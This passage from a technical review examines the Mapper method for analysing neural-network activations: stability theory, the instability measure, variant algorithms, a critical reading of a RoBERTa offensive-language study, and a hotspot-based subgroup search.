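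2. The lens values of any two linked points differ by less than gr, the width of an overlap.
3. Every part of the shape has a data point within δ/4.

The bottleneck distance is then at most

$$r + 2\omega(\delta),$$

where ω(δ) is the most that the lens can change over a distance δ. For a principal component or the norm, ω(δ) is at most δ. The six-interval example above breaks the second condition, since linked points on the long row differ by 1 in lens value and the overlap is only 0.53 wide.

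The theorem also leads to a procedure for choosing the settings automatically. The procedure fixes g between 1/3 and 1/2, draws a random subsample of roughly n/log n of the n points, and sets δ to the largest distance from any data point to its nearest point in the subsample. It then finds the largest difference in lens value between two points within δ of each other, and sets r slightly larger than that difference divided by g. For 300,000 vectors, the subsample would have about 24,000.

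Carrière and colleagues tried this on the diabetes study of 145 patients. With the distance to the farthest patient as the lens, the graph had two flares, like Carlsson's graph with a density lens. They resampled the patients 100 times, and both flares passed at 85% confidence. On 72 photographs of a duck from different angles, the method found the expected loop, but it did not pass. These confidence levels are provisional because the team had not proved that this kind of resampling is valid for Mapper. They have a proven alternative, but its margins of error were very large even with ten million points.

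### How well activations fit the assumptions

The statistical results assume that the points are independent draws from a smooth, bounded shape. Independence is reasonable if the analyst samples the inputs independently and takes one vector from each, but not if the graph contains every token of a sentence. Smoothness is more doubtful. Many image networks set negative values to zero, which can put sharp creases in the shape. The reach is zero at a crease, so no linking distance satisfies the first condition. Text is made of discrete tokens, so activations in a language model's early layers may be closer to separate clumps than to a smooth surface.

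The theory also requires the data to cover every part of the shape densely enough, but a rare failure is by definition thinly covered. If ten inputs in 300,000 belong to a group, the third condition requires δ to be at least four times as large as the gaps around those ten. That δ may be far too large for the crowded regions.

The automatic rule has a related weakness because it sets δ from a maximum. A subsample of 24,000 out of 300,000 misses any particular outlier 92% of the time, and δ is then at least as large as the distance from the outlier to its nearest neighbour. One vector with an unusual massive activation could therefore make δ large enough to merge everything. Before building one of their graphs, Carrière and colleagues removed outliers by filtering points according to the distance to their ten nearest neighbours. The same filter could delete the rare group of activations along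 with the outliers, especially if the group has fewer than ten members.

Sample size is another obstacle. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n/n)^(1/b), where n is the number of points and b is approximately the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as many points if b is 2 and about a thousand times as many if b is 10.

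The theorems are therefore more useful as a guide than as a guarantee. The second condition is easy to check on any dataset, and a cover that fails it will probably break some paths. The theorems also apply only when the overlap is below 50% and the clustering is single linkage, whereas most of the activation studies used DBSCAN.

### Measuring instability directly

Belchí and colleagues do not assume a smooth shape. They build several graphs, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and compare the graphs in pairs. For each pair, they match the clusters within each slice as well as possible, then calculate the share of points common to both graphs whose clusters still differ. The average over all pairs is the instability, which ranges from 0 to 1.

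They computed this for 1,000 points from two circles, with 2 to 22 intervals and overlaps from 2.5% to 50%. Ridges separated regions of low instability and mostly coincided with a change in the graph, such as the inner circle turning from a clump into a ring. The ring appeared at between 7 and 13 intervals when the number of intervals was odd, depending on the overlap, but took about 14 when it was even. Moving the boundaries of the intervals could therefore determine whether the graph showed the hole.

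The team recommends settings where instability is at a local minimum. It also identifies several causes of instability:

- small samples and slices with few points
- little overlap
- boundaries between clusters that run through crowded regions
- two ways of clustering a slice that are almost equally good.

Activations that shade gradually into one another are likely to have the last two problems.

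Belchí and colleagues prove that instability approaches zero as the sample grows, provided that each slice has a single best clustering and few points lie near the boundaries between clusters. The proof applies to clustering methods that minimise an objective function, such as k-means. DBSCAN doesn't choose clusters this way, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to most activation graphs, but their instability can still be measured.

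One practical drawback of the measurement is that it requires many graphs. The sweep over the two circles used 420 combinations of settings with 100 subsamples each, or 42,000 graphs. Rathore and colleagues needed 15 minutes for a layer of InceptionV1. At that rate, the same sweep would take more than a year, so an analyst would have to use far fewer settings or far fewer points.

The other drawback, which is more serious for rare failures, is that the score is an average over all points. If thirty inputs out of 10,000 change clusters every time, they add only 0.003 to the score, so a graph can look very stable even though the one group of interest never appears twice. The obvious fix is to compute the same disagreement over the group's inputs alone.

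### Any graph can be a Mapper graph

*Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* (Alvarado, Belton and colleagues, 2024) proves that an analyst who can choose the lens and cover freely can get any graph from any dataset with at least as many points as the graph has edges and isolated nodes combined. The analyst draws the graph and assigns at least one data point to each edge and each isolated node. For each node, the analyst then makes a cover set consisting of the node and all its edges, and treats every slice as one cluster. Two clusters then share a point exactly when an edge joins their nodes.

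This lens does not depend on where the points lie, so our thirteen points could produce a ring of thirteen nodes even though the data contain no ring. Alvarado and colleagues call the construction "admittedly quite contrived", but they also give a version with three ordinary numbers as the lens and convex sets as the cover.

Belton and Schnider (2026), in *The Inverse Mapper Problem for Two-Dimensional Data*, study a more realistic case, in which the data lie in a plane, the lens is one coordinate, and only neighbouring intervals overlap. Nodes from odd-numbered intervals then connect only to nodes from even-numbered ones, so every loop has an even number of nodes. But any tree (a connected graph without loops) is still possible if there are at least as many points as nodes and no three points lie on a line. A tree can have any pattern of branches, so one can still choose the cover and clusters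 to produce any pattern of flares.

The proof allows almost any choice of clusters, as long as the lines connecting the points within each cluster don't cross those of another cluster in the same slice. In practice, an analyst who has fixed the lens and cover usually changes only a radius and perhaps a minimum size. For the thirteen points with the original cover, changing the single-linkage distance gives only three different graphs.

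These theorems therefore show that a branch is weak evidence if the analyst was free to adjust everything until it appeared, not that published Mapper graphs are arbitrary. Choosing the settings because they produce a hotspot is one form of such adjustment. The evidence is stronger if analysts fix the settings in advance or report all the graphs they tried.

### Methods that make some of the choices

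Several variants of Mapper reduce the number of settings. F-Mapper and G-Mapper fit the cover to the lens values. F-Mapper uses fuzzy clustering, which lets a value belong partly to several clusters, so the intervals can have different lengths and overlaps. G-Mapper starts with a wide interval and keeps splitting any interval whose lens values don't look like a single bell curve. *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density* (2024) also adapts the intervals to the density of the lens values. These methods can help with norms, which pile up in a few intervals when the intervals are equal in length. However, they place the intervals using only the lens values, so a small group with ordinary lens values has almost no influence on the cover.

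Ball Mapper needs neither a lens nor a separate clustering step. It puts a ball of radius ε around a data point, then around another point that isn't yet in any ball, and repeats this until every point is in a ball. Each ball becomes a node, and an edge joins two balls that share a point. Taking the thirteen points from left to right with a radius of 1.5 turns the long row into a path of five nodes and the small group into a separate pair. If (7,5) comes before the other two upper points, one ball contains all three, and the small group becomes a single node. The graph therefore depends on the order of the data as well as the radius.

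Ball Mapper never discards a point as noise, which helps when looking for rare failures. But isolated points each get their own node, so the analyst may have many tiny nodes to check. Ball Mapper also has no lens that could separate a small group from a trail of points connecting the group to the main body.

Multiscale Mapper builds graphs from a sequence of increasingly coarse covers and records how long each component or loop lasts. This record is stable under small changes to the covers. Paluzo-Hidalgo's study of perceptrons builds on the same idea. But Carrière and Oudot, and also Belchí and colleagues, note that Multiscale Mapper's results are hard to relate to an ordinary Mapper graph. An engineer also can't immediately tell from a long-lasting loop which inputs to examine.

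An ensemble builds many graphs with different settings and counts how often two inputs end up in the same node or component, which identifies the inputs that group together. However, neighbouring settings give similar graphs, so a group that appears in 90 of 100 graphs has far fewer than 90 independent confirmations. *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a tool for comparing explanations of a model's predictions, instead selects one setting automatically, based on how stable its graph is.

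A learned lens is itself adjusted to improve a score of the graph. If the score rewards branches, finding a branch is not a discovery, because the lens was adjusted to produce them.

| Method | What it settles | What the user still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Carrière and colleagues | Linking distance and interval length | Lens, distance, overlap between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Stability score | Which of the tested settings change least | Lens, distance, settings to test, which stable setting to use |
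| Ensemble | Which groups recur across settings | Range of settings, how much agreement to require |
| F-Mapper | Position and length of the intervals | Lens, number of intervals, membership threshold, clustering |
| G-Mapper | Number and position of the intervals | Lens, when to stop splitting, overlap, clustering |
| Ball Mapper | Removes the lens and the clustering step | Distance, radius, order of the points |
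| Learned lens | The lens, within a chosen family | The family, the score, cover, clustering |
| Multiscale Mapper | Removes the need for a single cover | Lens, sequence of covers, clustering, how long a feature must last |

The user still has to choose the distance with all of these methods, and the lens with most of them. Belchí and colleagues mention one version that requires no choices, a two-tier Mapper for finding subgroups in gene-activity data. Its designers tailored it to that kind of data, and activations don't yet have an equivalent.

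### Why a stable graph can still be useless

The most stable Mapper graph is a single node. If we use one interval and a huge linking distance, every subsample gives the same graph, so the instability is zero and we learn nothing. Choosing settings by stability alone therefore favours coarse graphs, which are the most likely to hide a small group. Belchí and colleagues recognise that more complicated graphs tend to be less stable, and suggest looking for settings where the graph gains a lot of detail and instability rises only a little.

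A stable graph can also show groups that don't exist in the data. In another experiment, Belchí and colleagues drew points from a single bell-shaped cloud and set k-means to split every slice into two clusters. Instability fell as the sample grew from 200 points to 51,200, because with enough data k-means cuts the cloud in nearly the same place every time, even though the cloud has no real division.

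Topaz shows that something similar can happen without forcing a number of clusters. Suppose the data form one elongated Gaussian cloud and the lens is the first principal component. Among points with lens value c, the average of feature j is

$$E[X_j \mid f = c] = u_j c,$$

where $u_j$ is the weight of that feature in the component. If the weight is 0.1, points at lens values of −20 and 20 differ by 4 on average in that feature. Two regions of the graph will therefore have different average features simply because they lie at different places along the lens. Shuffling the group labels doesn't guard against this, because with enough data the real groups will always differ more than the shuffled ones.

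Topaz instead generates artificial data from one Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations as the real data, and runs the entire Mapper procedure on it many times. The test compares the largest difference in average features between groups in the real graph with the largest difference in the artificial graphs. Topaz applied it to four published analyses, including the breast cancer, congressional voting and basketball examples of Lum and colleagues. After allowing for groups made up of single outliers, none had differences significantly larger than those from a single cloud, at the 5% level.

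The four datasets may still have subgroups, because the test can miss obvious ones. In one simulation, Topaz mixed two groups whose averages differed by 2 in each of ten features, and the test detected the mixture in none of 200 datasets. The gap between the groups stretched the overall cloud, so the artificial clouds were stretched too and gave differences at least as large.

The test also gives false positives. It rejected a single heavy-tailed cloud 79.5% of the time and a single skewed cloud 23% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. A positive result on language-model activations might therefore reflect only their massive values. An analyst could reduce this problem by removing the dominant coordinates first or by generating the artificial data from a single cloud with similarly heavy tails.

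## A worked case on an offensive-language classifier

Rair and colleagues used Mapper to study how a language model classifies tweets that people disagree about. They published separate figures for each of their six lenses, so readers can check how much the conclusions depend on the lens, the clustering and the number of components.

### The tweets

For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five American crowd-workers judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority vote became its label. Rair and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on these labels and kept 3,057 tweets for testing.

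| Votes | All tweets | Test tweets | Offensive, among test tweets | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 (disputed) | 3,062 | 856 | 45.1% | 61.5% |
| 4 to 1 | 3,156 | 909 | 39.6% | 82.2% |
| 5 to 0 (unanimous) | 4,535 | 1,292 | 21.1% | 95.4% |

The model gets 61.5% of the disputed tweets right, which is about as well as one person does. When the vote is 3 to 2, an annotator picked at random from the five agrees with the majority 60% of the time. Always answering "not offensive" would get 54.9% of the disputed tweets right.

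The disagreement doesn't seem to come from careless work. Leonardelli and colleagues put a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five and removed workers who got too many of these wrong. When they read the disputed tweets, they found remarks that needed more context, anger aimed at nobody in particular, and many rhetorical questions.

The disputed tweets are also not rare. They make up 28% of the dataset, partly because Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately sought them out. Five preliminary classifiers agreed unanimously on about 92% of the raw tweets, and the team aimed to take two-thirds of its sample from the other 8%. Rair and colleagues used the votes to separate the tweets by level of agreement before building a graph for each level, so they could not have discovered the disputed group from the graphs.

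### The settings

Each point is the final-layer vector of a marker token that RoBERTa places at the start of the tweet. This vector can reflect the whole tweet, unlike the first token's vector in a left-to-right model.

The six lenses were the class direction, the first principal component, the norm, two random directions and eccentricity. Eccentricity here is the largest cosine distance from a tweet to any training tweet.

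The cover had 40 intervals with 30% overlap. If the 856 disputed tweets were spread evenly along the lens, each interval would hold about 30 of them.

The team clustered the tweets in each slice with HDBSCAN. According to its *API Reference*, HDBSCAN runs DBSCAN over a range of radii and looks for the most stable clusters, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a radius. The team set the minimum cluster size to 2, so two tweets are enough to make a node. By default, HDBSCAN never returns a single cluster. If a slice contains one compact group, HDBSCAN has to split it into smaller clusters or label points as noise.

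The team chose the cover by varying one setting at a time, using the unanimous tweets and one of the random directions. With 10 or 20 intervals, the graph merged distinct regions, and with 80 or 90 it broke into many isolated pieces. They judged 30 or 40 a good compromise. They also varied the overlap from 10% to 90%. At 10–20% the graph fragmented. Above 50% the repeated points produced spurious edges, which formed dense fans by 80–90%. They settled on an overlap of 30–40%.

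The team judged these graphs by their appearance, which is reasonable for exploration but doesn't show how the purity figures would change with the settings. Rair and colleagues report that the trend with the number of intervals holds for other models and for the disputed tweets, though the amount of fragmentation varies. They advise using the patterns to compare training conditions rather than treating them as fixed shapes.

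### Pure by prediction, mixed by label

For each graph, the team calculated the share of components with a purity of at least 90%, once using the model's predictions and once using the human labels. These are the averages over the six lenses, with the standard deviation between lenses:

| Votes | At least 90% pure by prediction | At least 90% pure by human label | Majority match |
|---|---|---|---|
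| 3 to 2 | 98.0% ± 2.4 | 31.5% ± 10.1 | 77.7% ± 20.5 |
| 4 to 1 | 98.0% ± 3.2 | 54.8% ± 15.1 | 94.1% ± 12.0 |
| 5 to 0 | 99.5% ± 1.2 | 81.8% ± 10.6 | 97.1% ± 3.9 |

Majority match is the share of components in which the most common prediction is also the most common human label.

Fine-tuning increased the label purity of components at every level of agreement, with the smallest gains for the disputed tweets. This matches what Yan and colleagues found in BERT-base.

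Rair and colleagues conclude that the model predicts region by region and is confident even where people disagree. They say accuracy alone doesn't reveal this tension between the uniform predictions and the mixed labels.

But most of the difference between the two purity columns follows from the model's accuracy. In a large component where every prediction is the same, the share of labels that match the prediction is the model's accuracy on those tweets. That accuracy is typically about 61.5% for disputed tweets, so such a component will rarely be 90% pure by label. Most such components of unanimous tweets will reach 90%, because accuracy there is about 95.4%.

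Small components follow the same pattern. Suppose every component contained three tweets with the same prediction, and the model's errors fell at random. A component would then be pure by label only if the model got all three right or all three wrong. With accuracy $a$, the probability of this is

$$a^3 + (1-a)^3,$$

which gives 29%, 56% and 87% for the three levels of agreement. The reported figures are 31.5%, 54.8% and 81.8%. Real components vary in size, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it shows that label purity could fall this much just because accuracy falls.

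### How many components the percentages describe

The percentages for individual lenses seem to be based on very few components. With the norm as the lens, 15.4% of the components of disputed tweets were pure by label, which is consistent with 2 out of 13. The table below gives the smallest whole-number counts that fit each percentage for the disputed tweets. These counts are inferred from the rounded percentages, and larger multiples would fit too.

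| Lens | Pure by prediction | Pure by label | Majority match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class direction | 100% (40 of 40) | 40.0% (16 of 40) | 81.2% (13 of 16) |
| First principal component | 97.5% (39 of 40) | 42.5% (17 of 40) | 75.0% (12 of 16) |
| Eccentricity | 100% (7 of 7) | 28.6% (2 of 7) | 100% (2 of 2) |
| Norm | 100% (13 of 13) | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 50.0% (1 of 2) |
| Random direction 1 | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 36.4% (8 of 22) | 100% (8 of 8) |
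| Random direction 2 | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 26.3% (5 of 19) | 60.0% (3 of 5) |

The counts also help resolve an inconsistency in the paper. The main text defines majority match over all components, but an appendix caption describes it as the match "among pure components". The counts fit the caption's definition better. A match of 50% can be one of two pure components but not a whole number out of all 13 components. Likewise, 60% can be three of five pure components but not a whole number out of all 19.

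If the caption is right, the 77.7% in the main table leaves out about two-thirds of the components of disputed tweets, including all those with the most mixed labels. That would make it poor evidence that the model follows the majority view across the disputed tweets. The average also gives the norm's two components the same weight as the class direction's sixteen.

The mismatched components are potentially the most interesting for finding failures. In each, nearly all of people's majority labels are one class and nearly all of the model's predictions are the other. There would be three with the class direction and four with the principal component. They may be tiny, though. In the example with three tweets per component and random errors, the model would get about 20% of the label-pure components of disputed tweets wrong by chance, close to the 22% implied by the main table. Printing the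 tweets in these components would show whether they have anything in common, but the paper's examples come from components with mixed labels.

### How surprising the uniform predictions are

The vectors come from the last layer, and little computation remains between them and the prediction. An answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?* describes RoBERTa's usual classification head as two small layers. Two nearly identical vectors will therefore almost always get the same prediction, so a cluster of such vectors is bound to contain mostly tweets with the same prediction, whether or not the tweets have anything else in common.

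Training can strengthen this effect. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes neural collapse, in which a classifier trained for long enough moves the last-layer vectors of each class towards the class average. In the extreme case, all training examples of a class have the same vector. The vectors of test tweets would be more spread out, and a fine-tuned model may stop well short of collapse. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting or such a collapse could explain the cleaner structure after fine-tuning.

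The random lenses support the same conclusion. On disputed tweets, 95.5% and 94.7% of their components were pure by prediction, so almost any lens gives this result, and the informative ones added little. On both the 4-to-1 and the unanimous tweets, one random direction gave higher label purity than the class direction or the principal component. The two random directions differed by 24 percentage points on the 4-to-1 tweets, so small differences between lenses probably mean little.

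The team also tried five pairs of lenses, with 20 intervals on each lens and 20% overlap. Between 95.9% and 100% of the components of disputed tweets were pure by prediction. Two of the five pairs have identical figures in every column at every level of agreement, so the five pairs may provide only four separate checks.

Rair and colleagues repeated the analysis on five more models. In their table, purity by prediction is only 54–69% for BERT-Base and 63–67% for DistilBERT, and between 78% and 95% for the other three, although they write that all five also had near-perfect purity by prediction. In all six models, the gap between purity by prediction and purity by label was largest for the disputed tweets.

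BERT-Base's result also shows that high purity by prediction isn't guaranteed, even in the last layer. Its accuracy was within two percentage points of RoBERTa-Large's at every level of agreement, so the graphs differ in some way that accuracy doesn't capture. The team suggests that smaller models have lower purity, but MiniLM is smaller than BERT-Base and reached 83–95%. Another possibility is that a few shared points joined the two classes in BERT-Base's graphs, since a single chain of edges can merge two large pure components into one mixed component.

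The paper's tables don't compare Mapper with the obvious baseline of running HDBSCAN once on all the test vectors, without slicing them, and measuring the purity of its clusters. If HDBSCAN alone also reached about 98% purity, Mapper's slices and edges would have contributed nothing to the main result. Rair and colleagues do say that future work should compare Mapper with other kinds of graph and add statistical tests.

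### Whether the classes really break into separate regions

The paper also claims that fine-tuning divides each class into several separate regions instead of one compact cluster. Its evidence is that each class appears in many components. But the number of components depends heavily on the lens. If the inferred counts are right, the same 856 vectors form 40 components with the class direction as the lens and only 7 with eccentricity. Excluding noise points, components average about 16 tweets in the first graph and nearly 120 in the second.

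HDBSCAN may be creating some of the extra pieces. By default, it doesn't allow a single cluster, so if the team kept that setting, it had to split every slice that contained one compact group. HDBSCAN's parameter guide suggests allowing a single cluster when the output has many small clusters but the data may have no real divisions. Rebuilding the graphs with that option would show how many of the regions remain.

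Rair and colleagues suggest that these separate regions help explain why linear probes, simple classifiers that separate classes with a flat boundary, often fail. Training one on the same vectors would test this directly. If it reproduced nearly all of RoBERTa's predictions, the classes would be easy to separate with a flat boundary, however many components each one had.

### The tweets missing from the graph

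HDBSCAN discarded very different numbers of tweets with different lenses:

| Lens | Disputed, before fine-tuning | Disputed, after | 4 to 1, after | Unanimous, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class direction | 20.1% | 26.6% | 27.4% | 20.0% |
| First principal component | 20.7% | 26.0% | 26.7% | 20.3% |
| Eccentricity | 10.0% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Norm | 21.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| Random direction 1 | 2.9% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 10.5% |
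| Random direction 2 | 2.2% | 6.3% | 6.5% | 7.1% |

After fine-tuning, the principal-component graph leaves out about 220 of the 856 disputed tweets, and the eccentricity graph leaves out about 30. Rair and colleagues consider these losses acceptable, which may be true for studying the overall shape of the data. But they are a serious problem for someone looking for unusual inputs, who could lose a quarter of the data before examining any nodes. Rair and colleagues also suggest that tweets near the class boundary are more likely to be treated as noise when the filter is the class direction or the principal component.

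Discarding these tweets may also inflate the purity figures, since tweets near the boundary are the most likely to make a component mixed. This can't fully explain the high purity, because the eccentricity graph kept over 96% of the disputed tweets and all of its components were still pure by prediction.

By default, HDBSCAN doesn't return a single cluster, which could explain much of the difference between lenses. After fine-tuning, the class direction and the principal component separate the two classes, so most slices contain only one. HDBSCAN can't return that class as one cluster, so it has to pick out smaller groups and may discard the tweets around them as noise. A slice by norm or eccentricity probably contains both classes, so HDBSCAN can return two natural clusters and should discard few tweets. This would fit the rise in noise after fine-tuning for the first two lenses and the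 fall for the other two.

If this explanation is right, many of the discarded tweets are ordinary, whereas the team's explanation implies that they are disproportionately borderline cases. Comparing the model's error rates on the discarded tweets and the others would help distinguish the two explanations. HDBSCAN also gives each clustered point an outlier score, so an analyst could rank the tweets that stay in the graph by how unusual they are.

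### What the examples add

The paper quotes three tweets from components with mixed labels. The first asks whether a particular Black life matters to Black Lives Matter, the second defends Trump's rallies, and the third accuses Florida's governor of trying to kill people. Annotators split 3 to 2 on each tweet, with the majority labeling the first and third offensive. The model classified all three as non-offensive with more than 96% confidence.

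These are good examples of overconfidence, but finding them doesn't require a graph. Sorting the disputed tweets by the model's confidence would put them near the top, and comparing average confidence with the 61.5% accuracy would show how common the problem is. Training used only the majority label, not the votes, so the model had no direct way to learn which tweets divide people.

A graph could be more useful for finding what the misjudged tweets have in common. Rair and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the groups reflect meaningful or accidental features. Rhetorical questions may be a shared feature, since Leonardelli and colleagues found many among the disputed tweets. If a component consisted mostly of rhetorical questions that the model misjudged, researchers could rewrite them as statements and see whether the predictions changed.

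## Picking out the unusual group and testing it

A finished graph may have hundreds of nodes, so the analyst has to decide which ones to inspect. If one of them holds a group with many errors, the analyst also has to test whether the group would have as many errors on new data.

### From nodes to a list of inputs

Most analysts start by colouring the nodes by an attribute. The colour of a node $v$ is the average of the attribute $A$ over the points in it:

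$$\hat A(v) = \frac{1}{|v|}\sum_{x \in v} A(x).$$

If $A$ is 1 for every input the model gets wrong and 0 for the others, this average is the node's error rate. For inputs without known answers, one can colour by estimated error instead, as *Topological structure of complex predictions* does.

Small nodes often have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model gets 5% of its inputs wrong and the graph has 500 nodes of five inputs each. Even if the errors fall at random, each node has a 2.3% chance of containing two or more, so about 11 nodes will have an error rate of at least 40%. It helps to print the number of distinct inputs and errors next to each colour.

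An analyst can also pick out small components by shape alone, but there may be many of them. Yan and colleagues built graphs of 27,504 words for each layer of BERT-base and got an average of 487 components and 823 nodes per layer, or fewer than two nodes per component. Separate components are common in a graph like that, so the analyst still needs to rank them, for example by error rate or by how often they reappear under other settings.

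One can extract a flare by starting at a node with a single neighbour and walking inwards until reaching a node with three or more, listing the inputs along the way. The stopping point is somewhat arbitrary because inputs near the junction are often close to ordinary, so it makes sense to read the list from the tip.

### Turning overlapping nodes into separate groups

One input can belong to several nodes, so the lists from two branches may overlap, which complicates comparing their error rates. Some researchers drop the shared inputs, which can bias the comparison. Topaz puts each input in whichever group of nodes contains most of the input's nodes, and leaves out inputs that are in no node.

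Datta, Ballal and colleagues (2023), in *MapperPlus*, present a more elaborate method. After building a Mapper graph in the usual way, it takes four more steps:

1. Split the graph into communities, which are densely connected sets of nodes. The algorithm chooses the number of communities itself.
2. Collect the data points in each community. These groups may still overlap.
3. Build a second graph in which every data point is its own node. The edge between two points has weight 1 for each Mapper node that contains both, plus $1/k$ for each slice of $k$ points that contains both.
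4. Split the second graph into the same number of groups as before, so that each point ends up in exactly one.

Both splits use random walks. A walk along the edges tends to stay inside a densely connected group, so the algorithm can repeatedly reassign each node according to how often walks from each group visit it.

In the thirteen-point example, (6,0) and (7,0) share two Mapper nodes and two slices of seven points, so their edge has weight 2 + 2/7, or about 2.29. The points (6,0) and (6,5) share the same two slices but no Mapper node, so their edge has weight 2/7, or about 0.29. The edge within the long row is eight times as strong as the edge to the small group.

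The $1/k$ edges also connect points that the clustering discarded as noise. MapperPlus therefore assigns every input to a group, but it may group an unusual input with ordinary ones.

Small flares are at risk in the first of these steps. The algorithm merges two communities if this raises the graph's modularity, a score that compares the edges inside communities with the number expected by chance. In an unweighted graph with $m$ edges, a merger raises modularity when

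$$e > \frac{d_1 d_2}{2m},$$

where $e$ is the number of edges between the two communities, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the total numbers of edge ends at their nodes. Suppose a flare of five nodes in a row hangs from the main body by one edge. It has nine edge ends. If the community next to it has 60 and the graph has 1,000 edges, the right-hand side is 0.27, so a single edge is enough to merge them. MapperPlus weights its edges, so its exact threshold will differ. Separate components are safe, because $e$ is zero.

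Datta and colleagues tested MapperPlus on four labelled datasets against three other methods that determine the number of groups automatically. They scored each method by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 if the groups match the labels exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Dataset | Points | True groups | MapperPlus: NMI (groups found) | Best other method: NMI (groups found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
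| Wine | 178 | 3 | 0.77 (4) | 0.53 (14) |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 2 | 0.53 (3) | 0.26 (50) |
| Iris | 150 | 3 | 0.73 (2) | 0.73 (2) |
| Rice | 3,810 | 2 | 0.57 (2) | 0.19 (97) |

MapperPlus did best on three of the four datasets and tied on Iris. But each dataset consists of two or three large groups, so these scores are weak evidence that MapperPlus can find thirty unusual inputs among thousands.

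The team then applied the method to 187 children who had received stem cell transplants, using 27 variables recorded before the transplant. Without using survival data, it formed groups of 83, 82 and 22 children, whose survival rates were 61%, 44% and 68% (p = 0.03). However, all 83 children in the first group were under ten, compared with seven of the 82 in the second, and the first group also had more closely matched donors. Age and donor match may explain the difference in survival between these two groups, and a doctor would already know both. The smallest group had the best survival, but with 15 survivors out of 22, its true rate could be from about 45% to 86%.

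### The hotspot algorithm

MapperPlus ignores the attribute when it forms groups. Loughrey, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *A novel method for subgroup discovery in precision medicine*, use the attribute to find the group, and then use the presence of such a group to choose the Mapper settings. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random lens. It is a weighted sum of the features in which at least half the weights are normally zero and the others are random numbers between −2.5 and 2.5.
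2. Build a Mapper graph for each combination of interval number and overlap.
3. Give each node its average attribute, and each edge the absolute difference between the averages at its two ends.
4. Merge nodes along the edges by single linkage, starting with the smallest differences. Stop at the largest gap between successive merging distances. The merged sets are the communities.
5. Reject a community if it has fewer points than a minimum σ₁. Also reject it if the rest of the graph isn't larger than it by at least σ₂, the median absolute deviation of the community sizes.
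6. Call a remaining community a hotspot if its average attribute differs from that of the rest of the graph by more than ε.

The user chooses σ₁ and ε. Loughrey and colleagues argue that a doctor can set these more easily than a lens or an overlap, because they are the smallest group worth knowing about and the smallest difference that matters.

Suppose five nodes in a row have error rates of 4%, 5%, 6%, 40% and 45%. Neighboring nodes differ by 1, 1, 34 and 5 points. The merging distances in order are 1, 1, 5 and 34, so the largest gap is between 5 and 34. Stopping before the merge at 34 leaves the first three nodes in one community and the last two in another, with average error rates of 5% and 42.5%. If the second community has enough inputs, it is a hotspot for any ε below 37.5 points.

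Now suppose the error rates are 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%. Each rate is 10 points above the last, so there is no gap between merges to show where to stop. The algorithm can therefore miss a flare along which the error rate rises steadily, even if the model gets nearly half the inputs at the tip wrong.

The team first tested the algorithm on 5,000 points forming two circles, one inside the other. They labelled 405 neighbouring points on the outer circle as Class 1 and used this label as the attribute. With one lens, five of the 15 covers they tried contained a hotspot. They chose the hotspot with the highest proportion of Class 1 points, which came from a graph with 25 intervals and 80% overlap. It contained 98% of the Class 1 points and had an F1 score of 0.979. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of Class 1 points that the hotspot contains and the share of the hotspot's points that are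 Class 1. The hotspot therefore missed about eight of the 405 points and included about nine others.

This shows that the algorithm can draw an accurate boundary around a region where the attribute is concentrated. The test was easy, though, because the team gave the algorithm the same labels they used to score it, and nearly every point in the region was Class 1 while no point outside it was. It would also be useful to scatter the 405 labels at random over both circles and count how often the algorithm still reports a hotspot.

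### A search through breast cancer patients

The second test used 1,429 ER+ patients from METABRIC. The team applied the transformation that Nicolau and colleagues had used to separate disease from normal variation, which left 575 genes. The attribute was whether the patient relapsed within ten years. The team tried 88 covers for each lens, combining 11 interval counts from 10 to 30 with eight overlaps from 10% to 45%. A hotspot needed at least 30 patients and a relapse rate at least 10 percentage points above the rest.

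They used the log-rank test to compare relapse-free survival in each hotspot with that of the other patients. They kept the hotspot with the lowest p-value, and stopped drawing lenses once one gave a significant result. That lens used 222 genes. With 24 intervals and 10% overlap, its best hotspot was a single node of 39 patients. Of these, 41% remained relapse-free at ten years, compared with 65% of the other patients (P = 0.006). The 39 patients came from all the standard subtypes, in proportions that did not differ significantly from those of the other patients.

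The hotspot was a single node, so it was one HDBSCAN cluster within one slice. The graph's edges, which distinguish Mapper from slicing and clustering, weren't needed to connect the hotspot's members.

The team then looked for the hotspot in 790 ER+ patients from TCGA. They kept the lens and the hotspot thresholds but searched the 88 covers again, because the lens values might have a different range in the new data. The hotspot with the lowest p-value (P = 0.04) came from a cover with 30 intervals and 30% overlap.

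The paper's results table lists 30 patients in this second group and 760 others, but the text gives the group's size as 19. The table is probably right. The minimum size was still 30, so the algorithm would have rejected a group of 19, and the discussion gives the group's share as 3.79%, which fits 30 out of a total of 790.

The survival gap in the table was also much smaller in TCGA, at 5 percentage points (54% in the hotspot and 59% among the others) instead of 24. The log-rank test compares whole curves, so the difference between them can still be significant when the gap at one time is small. But the outcome is given as relapse-free survival in the text and overall survival in the figure caption, so it is unclear which one the curves show.

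The evidence that the two groups have similar gene activity is stronger. The team used the 222 lens genes to measure each TCGA patient's distance from the centre of the METABRIC hotspot, and the TCGA hotspot was the closest cluster. The two hotspots also shared 694 genes whose activity set them apart from other patients. Chance alone would give about 310 shared genes if each hotspot's comparison covered about 20,000 genes. However, some of this agreement comes from using the same lens to help select both groups.

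### What the search costs

If there is no real difference, a test at the 0.05 level still gives a false positive 5% of the time. Among 88 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{88} \approx 0.99.$$

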